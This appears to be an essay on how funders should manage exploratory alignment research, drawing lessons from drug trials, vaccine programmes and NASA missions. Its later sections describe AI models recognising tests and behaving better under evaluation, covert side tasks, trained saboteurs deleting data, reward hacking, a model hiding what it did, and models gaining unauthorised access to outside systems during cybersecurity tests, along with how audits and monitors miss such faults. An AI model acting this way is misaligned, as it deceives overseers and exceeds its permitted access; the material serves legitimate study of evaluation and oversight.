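Releasing money in stages suits exploratory research when an early step is cheap compared with the rest and at least one plausible result of that step would change what the funder does next. Many alignment ideas meet the first condition, since a small team can often try a method on a modest model before anyone pays for large experiments. The second condition is harder to meet, because results on a modest model may not carry over to a stronger one.

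The funder should judge early stages by what the team found out. In the lemonade experiment, requiring a careful report on two untried locations before releasing more money would probably have encouraged exploration, whereas the profit target discouraged it. Nobody seems to have tested that version. Because a team can pad a report more easily than a profit figure, someone who understands the work and didn't choose the project would have to read it.

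Stages also need to be long enough for a team to fail and recover. HHMI's five years would be hard to copy in alignment, where several generations of AI systems may appear in that time. A funder who needs shorter stages can copy HHMI's other protection and make failure less damaging for researchers, for example by guaranteeing their salaries for a year after their project ends. The compensation in the lemonade experiment had a similar effect. Guaranteeing salaries is also cheap compared with continuing a failed project so that its staff still have jobs.

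If the goal is likely to change, a stopping rule based on results won't stay relevant, so a limit on money and time works better. The funder decides at the start how much she is willing to lose. Once that is spent, the team has to apply again, competing with other projects, to fund whatever it now wants to do. If nobody can think of an early result that would change the decision, the manager should decide on the whole project at the start, because a first stage would only delay the choice.

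## What does drug development show about stopping early and running ahead?

Drug companies have committed to drugs in stages for decades, because regulators won't approve a drug until it has passed a series of trials in people. Phase I trials, usually in a few dozen volunteers, mainly test safety. Phase II trials, in up to a few hundred patients, test whether the drug works. Phase III trials can involve thousands of patients, and if they go well, the company applies for approval. So many drugs have gone through these phases that managers can estimate the odds of success at each one, which few other research managers can do.

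A drug entering phase I had a 7.9% chance of approval at 2011–2020 success rates, according to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* (2026) mentions an analysis that puts recent overall rates closer to 5%, while the health data company IQVIA (2026) found industry-wide rates holding steady. But development is getting slower. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First-in-Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025.

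### Moving failures to the cheap stages

In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul, who ran research at the drug company Eli Lilly, and his colleagues calculated how many candidates a company needs at each stage to get one approved drug. The table shows their figures, with the success rates of 2011–2020 for comparison.

| Stage | Success rate, 2011–2020 | Success rate in the model | Cost per drug | Drugs needed per approval | Cost per approval |
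|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% | 54% | $15 million | 8.6 | $128 million |
| Phase II | 29% | 34% | $40 million | 4.6 | $185 million |
| Phase III | 58% | 70% | $150 million | 1.6 | $235 million |
| Application | 91% | 91% | $40 million | 1.1 | $44 million |

Discovery, laboratory work and animal tests add $281 million. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) puts the total at $873 million per approved drug, or $1,778 million including the cost of tying up money for years. These are averages, and the cost of a late trial varies greatly. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* puts the median direct cost of a single pivotal trial at about $19 million, but the average for heart drugs at $157 million.

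Paul and colleagues argued that companies should try to find out sooner which drugs will fail. In their model, of every 100 drugs that enter phase I, about 36 fail in phase II and 5 or 6 in phase III. If a company could identify all of these failures during phase I, it would save about $2.5 billion on later trials, or $211 million for each approved drug. It could therefore afford to spend nearly $25 million more on each drug in phase I, which is more than phase I costs.

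No real test is that good, and stopping good drugs by mistake is expensive. Suppose the test caught every bad drug but also stopped a quarter of the good ones. The company would spread the cost of discovery and early trials over fewer approvals and lose about two-thirds of the saving.

### The smallest trial that could settle the question

Lilly had already begun a similar experiment in the early 2000s, when it set up Chorus, a small independent unit that takes a drug only as far as proof of concept, meaning the first clear evidence in people that it works. In 2008 Chorus had 24 staff, who hired outside firms for manufacturing, animal tests and trials. Its managers expected most of their drugs to fail, and nobody in the unit followed a drug into later development, so staff had less reason to want any particular drug to succeed.

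In *Lilly's Chorus Experiment*, Longman describes how the Chorus unit planned its trials. Chorus assumed that a new drug had a 10% chance of reaching the market, and looked for the cheapest set of tests in which a good result would raise that chance to at least 25%. This is a fairly modest demand, since a test that 75% of eventual winners and 25% of eventual losers pass would meet it. The percentages were the managers' own judgements, guided by experience with earlier drugs.

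One of Chorus's first drugs was a painkiller that Lilly had shelved because a chemically similar one was toxic. Developing a slow-release pill would have taken time, so Chorus imitated one by giving volunteers the drug as a liquid every half hour for six hours. It tested the drug on just 35 healthy people, using a mildly painful stimulus and measuring how much the drug shrank the sensitive area around it. The drug did as well as gabapentin, an existing medicine, and clearly better than a placebo. Chorus reached this result in 29 months for $3.2 million, when Lilly's average time to proof of concept was 40 months.

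The unit also ended a project that Lilly had been unable to stop. After three years of work on a drug for psychosis, brain scans showed that very little of it reached the brain. The team argued that a tiny amount might be enough, and carried on for two more years. Lilly then handed the drug to Chorus, which ran a few small trials and showed within seven months that it had no benefit. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) describes this case and an opposite one, in which Lilly had abandoned a drug for fear that it would damage eyesight. Chorus found that it did not, and the drug went back into development.

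Chorus's longer record also looks good. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) reports substantial savings in time and cost over its first decade. *Open innovation and external sources of innovation* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and colleagues, 2018) reports that 54% of Chorus's drugs succeeded in phase II, against 29% for Lilly's usual process, and that Chorus was 3 to 10 times as productive.

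Chorus gains some of that advantage by postponing work on large-scale manufacturing, the final form of the drug and long safety studies in animals. Its managers expected Lilly to need another 6 to 12 months to finish this work after a good result, which could cancel out all 11 months saved on the painkiller. The method therefore saves money mainly on drugs that fail, and may do little to speed up the ones that work.

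The comparison with the rest of Lilly isn't a fair test either. Chorus avoided drugs that were hard to manufacture and drugs whose effect on survival is hard to predict from a small early trial, such as those for heart failure. Its sample was also small, with about 15 projects under way at a time. Lilly employees wrote the ten-year review, and Chorus's founder co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article. Roche had tried a similar approach in the late 1990s and dropped it, and Wyeth studied Chorus and decided against copying it.

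Chorus did not visibly transform Lilly as a whole either. Between 2006 and 2014, Lilly spent about $10 billion on research for each new drug approved in the United States, the second-highest figure among the 13 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues compared. This doesn't count against the Chorus method, because most of those drugs must have started development before Chorus existed, and Chorus received only about a tenth of Lilly's early-stage spending. But the evidence for the method comes from Chorus's own projects rather than from Lilly's overall output.

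### AstraZeneca's five questions

AstraZeneca tried to change how the whole company chose its drugs. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviews the company's projects from 2005 to 2010. Most drugs that failed before or during phase I failed because they were unsafe, while most that failed in phases II and III didn't work well enough. According to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), the company had been moving more drugs than average into late development, where they failed at a higher rate than other companies' drugs.

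From 2011 AstraZeneca based its decisions on five questions, which it called the five Rs:

- Right target: does the molecule that the drug acts on really play a part in the disease?
- Right tissue: does enough of the drug reach the part of the body where it has to work?
- Right safety: is the margin between a useful dose and a harmful one wide enough?
- Right patient: which people are most likely to benefit?
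- Right commercial potential: would anyone pay for it, given the other treatments available?

Lilly's psychosis drug failed on the second question years before Lilly stopped developing it. AstraZeneca also improved its laboratory tests of targets and safety, and tried to reward people for finding out the truth about a drug rather than for keeping it in development. It reported in 2018 that the share of candidate drugs completing phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. It has since reported 23% for later years.

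It is hard to say how much of the fivefold rise the five questions caused. AstraZeneca assessed itself by comparing one period with another, and no similar group of projects continued under the old rules. The company also made the change because its results had been below the industry average, and results tend to improve after an unusually bad run whatever managers do.

The timing is another difficulty. In Paul and colleagues' model, a drug takes an average of about seven and a half years to get from the start of animal testing to the end of phase III, so a drug that AstraZeneca picked in 2011 would typically have finished in 2018 or 2019. Most of the drugs that finished phase III between 2012 and 2016 must therefore have been chosen before the new rules, though the rules could still have affected which of them the company kept.

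A company can also raise its success rate by taking fewer risks. BioCentury objected that AstraZeneca's data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that unfamiliar biology would be a harder test. The rate also doesn't show how many drugs succeed. A company that starts 100 drugs and succeeds with 4% gets four medicines, while one that starts 20 and succeeds with 19% also gets about four. The second company has probably spent much less, but it hasn't found more medicines. An alignment funder who judged teams by the share of projects that met their goals would likewise reward teams for picking easy goals.

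### Companies with only one drug

Whether a manager stops a weak project may depend on what she would do next. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered phase I between 1990 and 2002. It compared mature companies, which had many drugs in development, with small ones, which usually had one or two and no product on the market. It also separated the small companies with more than $30 million in cash from the rest.

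| Type of company | Drugs in phase I | Moved to phase II within two years | Of those, moved to phase III within three years | Share of phase I drugs that reached phase III in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) | 16% |
| Small, with little cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) | 13% |
| Small, with more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) | 2% |

The small companies with plenty of cash moved three-quarters of their drugs into phase II, and only one of those 31 drugs went on to phase III. Tumours shrank in about 4% of the patients in their phase II trials, compared with 12% in the mature companies' trials. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with a single drug are reluctant to stop developing it because they may then lose the company, or at least the value of what they know about that drug. A manager at a large company can move on to the next candidate. Companies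 short of cash have to persuade outside investors to pay for phase II, which makes it harder to continue with a poor drug.

The data don't support the alternative explanation that small companies were taking bigger risks for bigger potential gains. Their drugs were about as novel as the mature companies' drugs and aimed at markets of similar size, and the few that reached the market sold less. However, sales also depend on marketing, which large companies do better.

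The last column of the table suggests that reluctance to stop can't be the full explanation. If two groups of companies began with equally good drugs, and one group put more weak ones into phase II, the extra drugs would fail there and about the same share of the original drugs would still reach phase III. But the share was 16% for mature companies and 2% for small ones with cash. Those small companies probably started with worse drugs or ran their trials less well. They may also have been too slow to stop, but the study can't fully separate the two effects, and its most striking result is based on 31 drugs.

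The study also shows why a high phase I success rate can mislead. "Success" in phase I usually means that the company decided to continue. IQVIA reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed phase I in the latest three-year period, and compares them with other programmes at similar companies. The 75% rate may reflect a real benefit, but the cash-rich companies in the older study had the same rate and almost no success later.

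An alignment group with only one research agenda is in a similar position to a company with one drug. A large grant tied to that agenda could make it easier for the group to carry on after bad results, whereas guaranteed salaries would make it easier to stop.

### Buying vaccines before the results

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government began in May 2020, took nearly the opposite approach to Chorus. It aimed to have 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. Vaccine developers normally finish one phase before paying for the next, and build factories once they are fairly sure of success. Operation Warp Speed overlapped these steps and paid for manufacturing during the trials.

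It backed six main candidates, two on each of three platforms, or basic technologies. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a protein from the virus, viral vector vaccines use a harmless virus to carry the gene for that protein, and protein vaccines contain the protein itself. The government announced the amounts below between March and August 2020, before any of the large trials had produced results.

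| Vaccine | Platform | Announced commitment | US emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.5 billion | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.5 billion | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca–Oxford | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | Never |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion | Never |

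These commitments total about $10.8 billion. If the government had put everything into the two protein vaccines, which used the most familiar of the three technologies, Americans would have waited until 2022 for a vaccine. The programme still missed its delivery target by a wide margin. GAO counted about 64 million doses released by the end of January 2021. Pfizer is also an imperfect example of public risk-taking, because it took no American money for development. It paid for its trials and factories itself, and the government promised to buy its doses if regulators authorised the vaccine.

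The same calculation explains why Chorus delays manufacturing work and Warp Speed paid for it early. Suppose preparing for the next step now costs K, saves T months if the drug works, and is wasted if it doesn't. If the chance of success is p and each month saved is worth v, running ahead is worthwhile when p × T × v is greater than (1 − p) × K. If the drug works, the company would have had to spend K later anyway, so only failures add to its costs.

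For an ordinary drug with a 10% chance of success, running ahead with $20 million of preparations to save nine months pays only if each month saved is worth more than $20 million. At a 50% chance, the threshold falls to about $2.2 million a month, which is one reason to get a quick answer first and prepare afterwards. For a vaccine with a 10% chance of success, $1 billion of early manufacturing and six months to gain, the threshold is $1.5 billion a month. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in October 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion in lost output and damage to health, so a month was worth far more than $1.5 billion.

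The deadline and the benefits justified the spending, but the programme also depended on trials that could give a clear answer quickly. Pfizer's large trial started in late July 2020 with a target of tens of thousands of people, half of whom received a placebo. By November, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with COVID-19, against 8 in the vaccine group, a difference large enough to settle whether the vaccine worked. The government ran ahead only in making doses and waited for trial results before giving them to the public, so it could have thrown the doses away if the results had been bad.

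Scientists also knew a good deal at the start. Earlier work on related coronaviruses had pointed to the spike protein on the virus's surface as a target, and all six vaccines used it. The three platforms protected the programme against problems with manufacturing or a particular technology, but if the spike had been the wrong target, all six vaccines would probably have failed. The search for an HIV vaccine shows how much this early knowledge mattered. By 2020, researchers had been looking for more than 30 years without success, even though they had run large trials that could have detected an effective vaccine.

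Alignment programmes can likewise hire people, secure computing power and build tools for methods that may fail, but they have no trial like Pfizer's for finding out which method to rely on.

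## How good must a measure of success be to guide research?

Pfizer's trial measured how many people fell ill, which was the outcome that mattered. Most research managers have to make decisions long before they can see the outcome they care about, so they rely on quicker measures, such as laboratory tests, benchmarks or expert judgement.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) argues that small differences in a measure's predictive validity (how closely its scores track the real outcome) can outweigh huge differences in the amount of testing. Scannell and Bosley were trying to explain why the research cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists and biologists became enormously faster at making and testing compounds. They suspect that companies were testing more candidates with less accurate tests.

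### Better tests or more candidates

Their mathematical model treats research as a search through many candidates, few of which are good. Each candidate has a true value, such as how well a drug would work in patients, and a test gives it a score. Researchers take forward the candidates that score above a threshold. Predictive validity is the correlation between scores and true values, written r. At r = 0 the scores are no better than choosing at random, and at r = 1 they rank every candidate correctly. In the model, scores and true values both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Other distributions often gave similar results, but not always.

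A simplified version shows why accuracy matters so much. Put scores and true values on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate that scores s then has an expected true value of r × s, because the score only partly reflects true value. If a manager tests N candidates and picks the top scorer, its expected true value is r times the expected highest of N scores. That highest score averages 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so the true value of the manager's pick averages:

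| Predictive validity (r) | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 2.26 | 2.92 |

Testing ten candidates at r = 0.6 yields about as much as testing 1,000 at r = 0.3. A manager with 1,000 candidates and a test at r = 0.3 could raise her average from 0.97 to 1.30 by improving the test to r = 0.4. If she kept the original test, testing 10,000 candidates would raise the average only to 1.16, and testing 100,000 would raise it to 1.32.

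Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern in the chance that a chosen candidate is good enough to succeed. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good enough and a company tests 10,000. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance of a good pick, from 5% to 10%. To double it by testing more candidates instead, the company would have to test about 40 times as many. When good candidates are rare, raising r by 0.1 often improves the chance more than testing 10 times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing 100 times as many.

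Adding approaches helps more when there are few to start with, as there usually are in alignment. Going from 10 approaches to 100 helps more than raising r from 0.3 to 0.4, but few funders can find ten times as many approaches. Going from 10 to 20 helps about as much as raising r from 0.3 to 0.36, and it doubles the cost.

Suppose one alignment approach in ten is good, and a funder relies on the one that scores best. The chance that she has picked a good one depends on both numbers:

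| Predictive validity (r) | 10 approaches | 100 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 34% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 96% |
| 1 | 65% | Almost 100% |

How good the measure must be therefore depends on what the funder uses it for. With ten approaches, a measure at r = 0.3 doubles her chance of picking a good one, though she would still be wrong four times in five. Such a measure is well worth having when she is deciding where to spend next year's money, because a mistake costs her a year's grant. It is far too unreliable for deciding whether to trust a method to keep a powerful AI system safe.

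Using several weak tests in a row is a poor substitute for one accurate test. In another of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a company with a single test at r = 0.9 had to screen 14 candidates for each good one it found. With two tests at 0.7 it had to screen 33, and with three at 0.6, 70. Two tests may agree because they share a mistake, and adding a second test can make the choice worse if it mostly repeats the first and tracks the real outcome poorly.

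### Antibiotics, hepatitis C and strokes

In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested at most a few hundred dyes on bacteria and infected mice, and found the first useful sulfa drug. One of the early dyes did nothing to bacteria in a dish, so a scientist who used only that test would have rejected it. But it protected the mice, because their bodies turned it into its active form.

By 1995 drug companies were looking for antibiotics by testing compounds against single proteins taken from bacteria. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these searches, with up to 500,000 compounds in each, and found nothing worth taking into clinical trials as a broad-spectrum drug. In a wider count, 34 companies had together run more than 125 such searches without finding a credible candidate. Scannell and colleagues think the main reason is that a compound can block an isolated protein but fail to enter a living bacterium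 or stay inside it. Any compound that cured Domagk's infected mice had already entered the bacteria and stayed there.

In their model, the best of 200 compounds at r = 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of 10 million at r = 0.2. Nobody measured those two correlations, though, and the later companies also wanted drugs that worked against many kinds of bacteria, which is harder.

Hepatitis C research advanced once scientists had a better test. They isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. About a decade later, researchers made replicons, which are shortened copies of the virus's genetic material that multiply reliably inside cells. Replicons are less realistic because they lack part of the virus, but they keep the machinery that copies it. Companies used them to develop the whole first wave of drugs that act directly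 on the virus. Those drugs can cure the disease quickly, and patients tolerate them much better than the earlier treatment.

A test also has to match the conditions of use. In 19 published animal studies of tirilazad, a drug for strokes, researchers typically gave the drug 10 minutes after the stroke began. In the human trials, which failed, the typical delay was five hours. The animal results might be correct for patients treated within 10 minutes, but hardly any patients are treated that quickly. Scannell and colleagues use the term "domain of validity" for the range of conditions in which a test predicts well, and complain that drug researchers seldom state this range.

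### Why nobody knows the true figure

Scannell and colleagues compare predictive validity to dark matter, because it seems to explain a lot but researchers can rarely measure it directly. Drug companies try only a tiny fraction of compounds in people, all of which passed earlier tests, so nobody finds out how the rejected compounds would have done. Even with good data, a researcher would need hundreds of cases to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence.

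The mathematics is solid given its assumptions, but the claim that falling predictive validity raised the cost of drugs is a hypothesis, supported mainly by cases that fit it. Scannell runs a consultancy whose clients include firms selling laboratory models of disease, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

Scannell and colleagues recommend rough estimation. An expert should say something like "probably 0.7, and very likely between 0.4 and 0.8" instead of giving a test four out of five, because a number with a range is easier to check and shows how unsure the expert is. Where possible, researchers should run the test on drugs whose value they already know. AstraZeneca's five questions came partly from a similar look back at its own failures. If nobody can improve a poor test, Scannell and colleagues advise spending as little as possible on it.

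### Quick outcomes that mislead

A substitute outcome is a result that researchers can measure soon and use in place of one they care about more. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

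Extra heartbeats predicted death well when left untreated, but they were a poor guide to what would happen when a drug removed them. Similarly, a model that writes about deceiving its users may well be more dangerous than one that doesn't, but if a developer trains it to stop writing such things, it may remain dangerous without showing the warning sign.

Substitute outcomes are common in cancer research. Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad (2015) examined 54 US approvals of cancer drugs from 2008 to 2012 and found that regulators had based 36 of them on substitutes such as tumour shrinkage. Several years later, trials had shown that 5 of those 36 drugs helped patients live longer. Trials of another 18 had not shown this, and the effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown. Some of the 18 may help more than these results suggest, because patients in a trial's comparison group often get the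 new drug later, which hides its benefit.

Managers can't solve the problem just by insisting on the real outcome. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that companies run fewer trials on cancers that patients survive for longer. Trials that measure survival take many years in early-stage cancer, and the company's patents are running out in the meantime. The pattern was largely absent in blood cancers, where regulators accept quicker substitutes for survival. Budish and colleagues therefore see good substitutes as a way to encourage long-term research.

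Researchers who have no quick measure of success drift towards problems that give quick answers, but a bad measure leads them to solve the wrong problem. An alignment researcher on a one-year grant has the same incentive to seek quick answers as a drug company with an expiring patent. Interpretability teams that judge their tools on proxy tasks run the same risk as the heart doctors.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

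In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. They collected scores for dozens of language models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used a standard statistical method to find the single scale that best summarised those scores. This scale captured about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models, and they treated each model's position on it as its general capability. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking.

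Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which grades how well a model answers 80 sets of questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

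A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability may be correct, because a real safety property might improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a benchmark that measured nothing would have one too. Their method shows whether a measure adds information to a capability score, but showing whether it predicts safe behaviour would require data on how the models behaved in use. The two alignment benchmarks measured little more than which answers people prefer.

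The models in that study are now far out of date, and some of the most important tests have also changed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Scores on such a test are less likely to rise with general ability, because a more capable model could also be better at sabotage.

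Even a perfect measure of a model's alignment would not measure its risk. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned release on essentially every dimension it could measure. It also thought the model probably posed more alignment risk than any earlier one, because staff trusted it with harder work and watched it less. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

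### Models that recognise a test

In the newer tests, an AI model, unlike a laboratory mouse, may work out that it is being tested and behave differently. Futurism reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, recognised when it was being tested, and that Anthropic accepted that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy research institute, explains that a model may present itself as more honest and cooperative than it would be in real use, especially if it infers that it must look safe to be released.

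Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass a test, and the test exposes 90% of dangerous ones. A model that passes then has only a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that 60% of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, while the test still exposes 90% of the rest. A model that passes now has a 6.6% chance of being dangerous, so passing is rather weak evidence of safety. If those models recognise every test, running more tests can't bring the chance below 6.25%.

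The company would have trouble noticing the difference. The safe models pass in both cases, and a few dangerous ones still fail, so the test seems to work. The blogger thezvi, discussing a later Anthropic report from August 2026 in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks recognition could weaken alignment tests considerably, and would weaken them far more if a model really were dangerous.

Researchers can look for models that mention being tested, but this misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. For one set of simulated audits, Anthropic chose the main cases from conversations in which the model never said it was in a test, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler recognition. For Mythos Preview, the company also suppressed internal patterns that its researchers associate with recognising tests, and reran some of the tests. Some kinds of bad behaviour,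 such as going along with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, while deception and power-seeking changed little. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would reveal a model that behaved well only because it recognised tests.

Anthropic relies most on watching the model do real work inside the company. If the model mistakes this work for a test, that doesn't spoil the evidence, because how it behaves in real work is what matters. But ordinary work seldom includes the strange or extreme situations in which a hidden fault might appear.

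### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model reports its reasoning completely and accurately, because several studies have found models leaving out important and unflattering information.

The company makes the narrower claim that if a plan is complicated enough to need many steps, some of it should appear in what the model writes. A model can do only a limited amount of thinking between one written word and the next, so it has to write down the steps of a long calculation to benefit from them. In one check, researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, it wasn't using the wording to carry information that a human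 reader would miss.

That argument gets weaker as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. Mythos Preview was the first Claude model to complete a secret side task undetected while writing long reasoning, though it rarely succeeded. Anthropic still judged in its August 2026 report that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, partly because they were poor at reasoning without writing it down. thezvi thinks this is probably true for now but will become less true.

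Training can also damage this evidence. If the program that scores a model's work can see its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Similarly, a heart patient's extra beats no longer indicated the same thing once doctors treated them. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning hidden from the scoring program, but a technical error exposed it in about 8% of the episodes in one phase of Mythos Preview's training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning.

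The company also keeps its audits and its monitoring of real use out of training, much as statisticians hold back data to check a prediction. When either reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple test for it and use a third set of examples to fix it. This can't completely prevent the audits from influencing training, because the people who design the training know what the audits look for.

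### Planting faults to test the auditors

Drug researchers can check a test by trying it on drugs they already understand. Alignment researchers have no collection of naturally dangerous models, so they train a fault into a model and ask auditors who don't know about the fault to find it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and kept two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He identified all five models correctly and was more than 97% sure about the saboteurs.

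The automated auditor on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged the incriminating conversations almost every time, but those flags disappeared when it averaged its scores over thousands of conversations and wrote a summary. The human found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Anyone who judges a model by its average safety score could make the same mistake, because one clear act of sabotage matters more than a slightly better average.

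Three saboteurs are too few to estimate a detection rate. An audit that detected only 37% of such models would still find three out of three about one time in 20. The saboteurs were also easy to detect, since nobody had trained them to hide their behaviour or to recognise tests. But the two harmless models behaved worse than the models Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. The automated auditor would have found all three if Anthropic had compared the saboteurs with an ordinary Claude model.

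By April 2026 Anthropic had run four exercises of this kind. In the latest, which was harder, its audit missed the planted fault. The model wrote flawed code only in circumstances that neither the audit nor the company's normal work produced. Anthropic's monitoring of real use did detect the harmful behaviour when it occurred.

Anthropic has tested its monitoring of training in a similar way, using known examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. The monitor detected about 90% of them. It was much less reliable after a model had used its feedback to repeatedly rewrite the examples to look innocent. Anthropic later corrected its report to say that this test had covered only one component of the monitoring.

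Tests with planted faults also can't show whether those faults resemble the ones that ordinary training produces. Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, so even an auditor who finds every one has shown skill only with foreseen problems. Unforeseeable problems may look quite different. UK AISI says its own simulations might miss, for example, a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of succeeding.

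*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out a further limitation of human auditors, which is that they can't play the same game twice because they remember the answer. An automated auditor can repeat a game many times, so researchers can measure how often it succeeds and compare two versions of the auditor. But the result applies to the automated auditor, and the 2026 exercise depended on a person.

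### Learning from incidents

Incidents in real use are the closest equivalent in alignment research to the final outcome of a drug trial. When Anthropic's staff began using early versions of Mythos Preview, the most worrying behaviour appeared in complicated real work rather than in the company's tests. The model sometimes took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases seemed to hide what it had done. Monitoring during training had shown loosely similar behaviour, but the company hadn't known how serious it would be. This is direct evidence against the tests' predictive validity.

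Rare faults are especially likely to appear first in use. If a fault shows up in one conversation in 1,000, an audit of 2,100 random conversations has an 88% chance of including it. If it shows up in one in 100,000, the chance is only 2%, yet a popular model would produce it many times a day. Auditors improve these odds by choosing situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, but only for the kinds they have in mind.

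Incidents are useful only if somebody notices them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. thezvi points out that Anthropic overlooked the internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a review, and asks whether it would notice other problems.

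Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

A period with no recorded incidents is harder to interpret. Models may be safe, monitoring may be poor, or no model may yet have had a good opportunity to do harm. If the first serious incident is irreversible, it comes too late to correct the measure.

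Companies could learn more from the incidents they do find if auditors recorded predictions before each release. Auditors would write down how likely they think each kind of misbehaviour is, as the auditor in the sabotage exercise did, and someone else would compare those estimates with what happened over the following months. Scannell and colleagues recommend something similar for drug tests. No company releases enough models to measure r precisely this way. But if auditors kept giving low odds to the kind of behaviour that then turned up, a few releases would be enough to show that their tests were missing it.

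## When do many cheap space missions beat one expensive mission?

When tests predict results poorly, a manager can still learn by trying things for real, as long as she can tolerate the failures. NASA has run several programmes on this principle since the 1990s. It has also built a few spacecraft so expensive that it couldn't afford to lose one.

### Faster, better, cheaper

Daniel Goldin became head of NASA in 1992 and called for missions that were "faster, better, cheaper", with small teams, short schedules and less oversight. In *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, Ward (2010), an American air force officer, reviews the 16 missions that NASA flew under this slogan. Five went to Mars, one to the Moon and two to comets and asteroids. The rest were three space telescopes, four Earth satellites and a test of a new engine.

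Some of the cheap missions did extremely well. NEAR, a probe to the asteroid Eros, launched 27 months after NASA funded it and cost $122 million, against an estimate of $200 million. It ended its mission by landing on Eros, which it wasn't designed to do. Nine of the first ten cheap missions succeeded, but five of the last six failed, four of them in 1999.

Whether this was a good record depends on the measure:

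| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All NASA payloads launched in eight years | 136 of 146 worked (93%) |
| "Faster, better, cheaper" missions | 10 of 16 worked (63%) |
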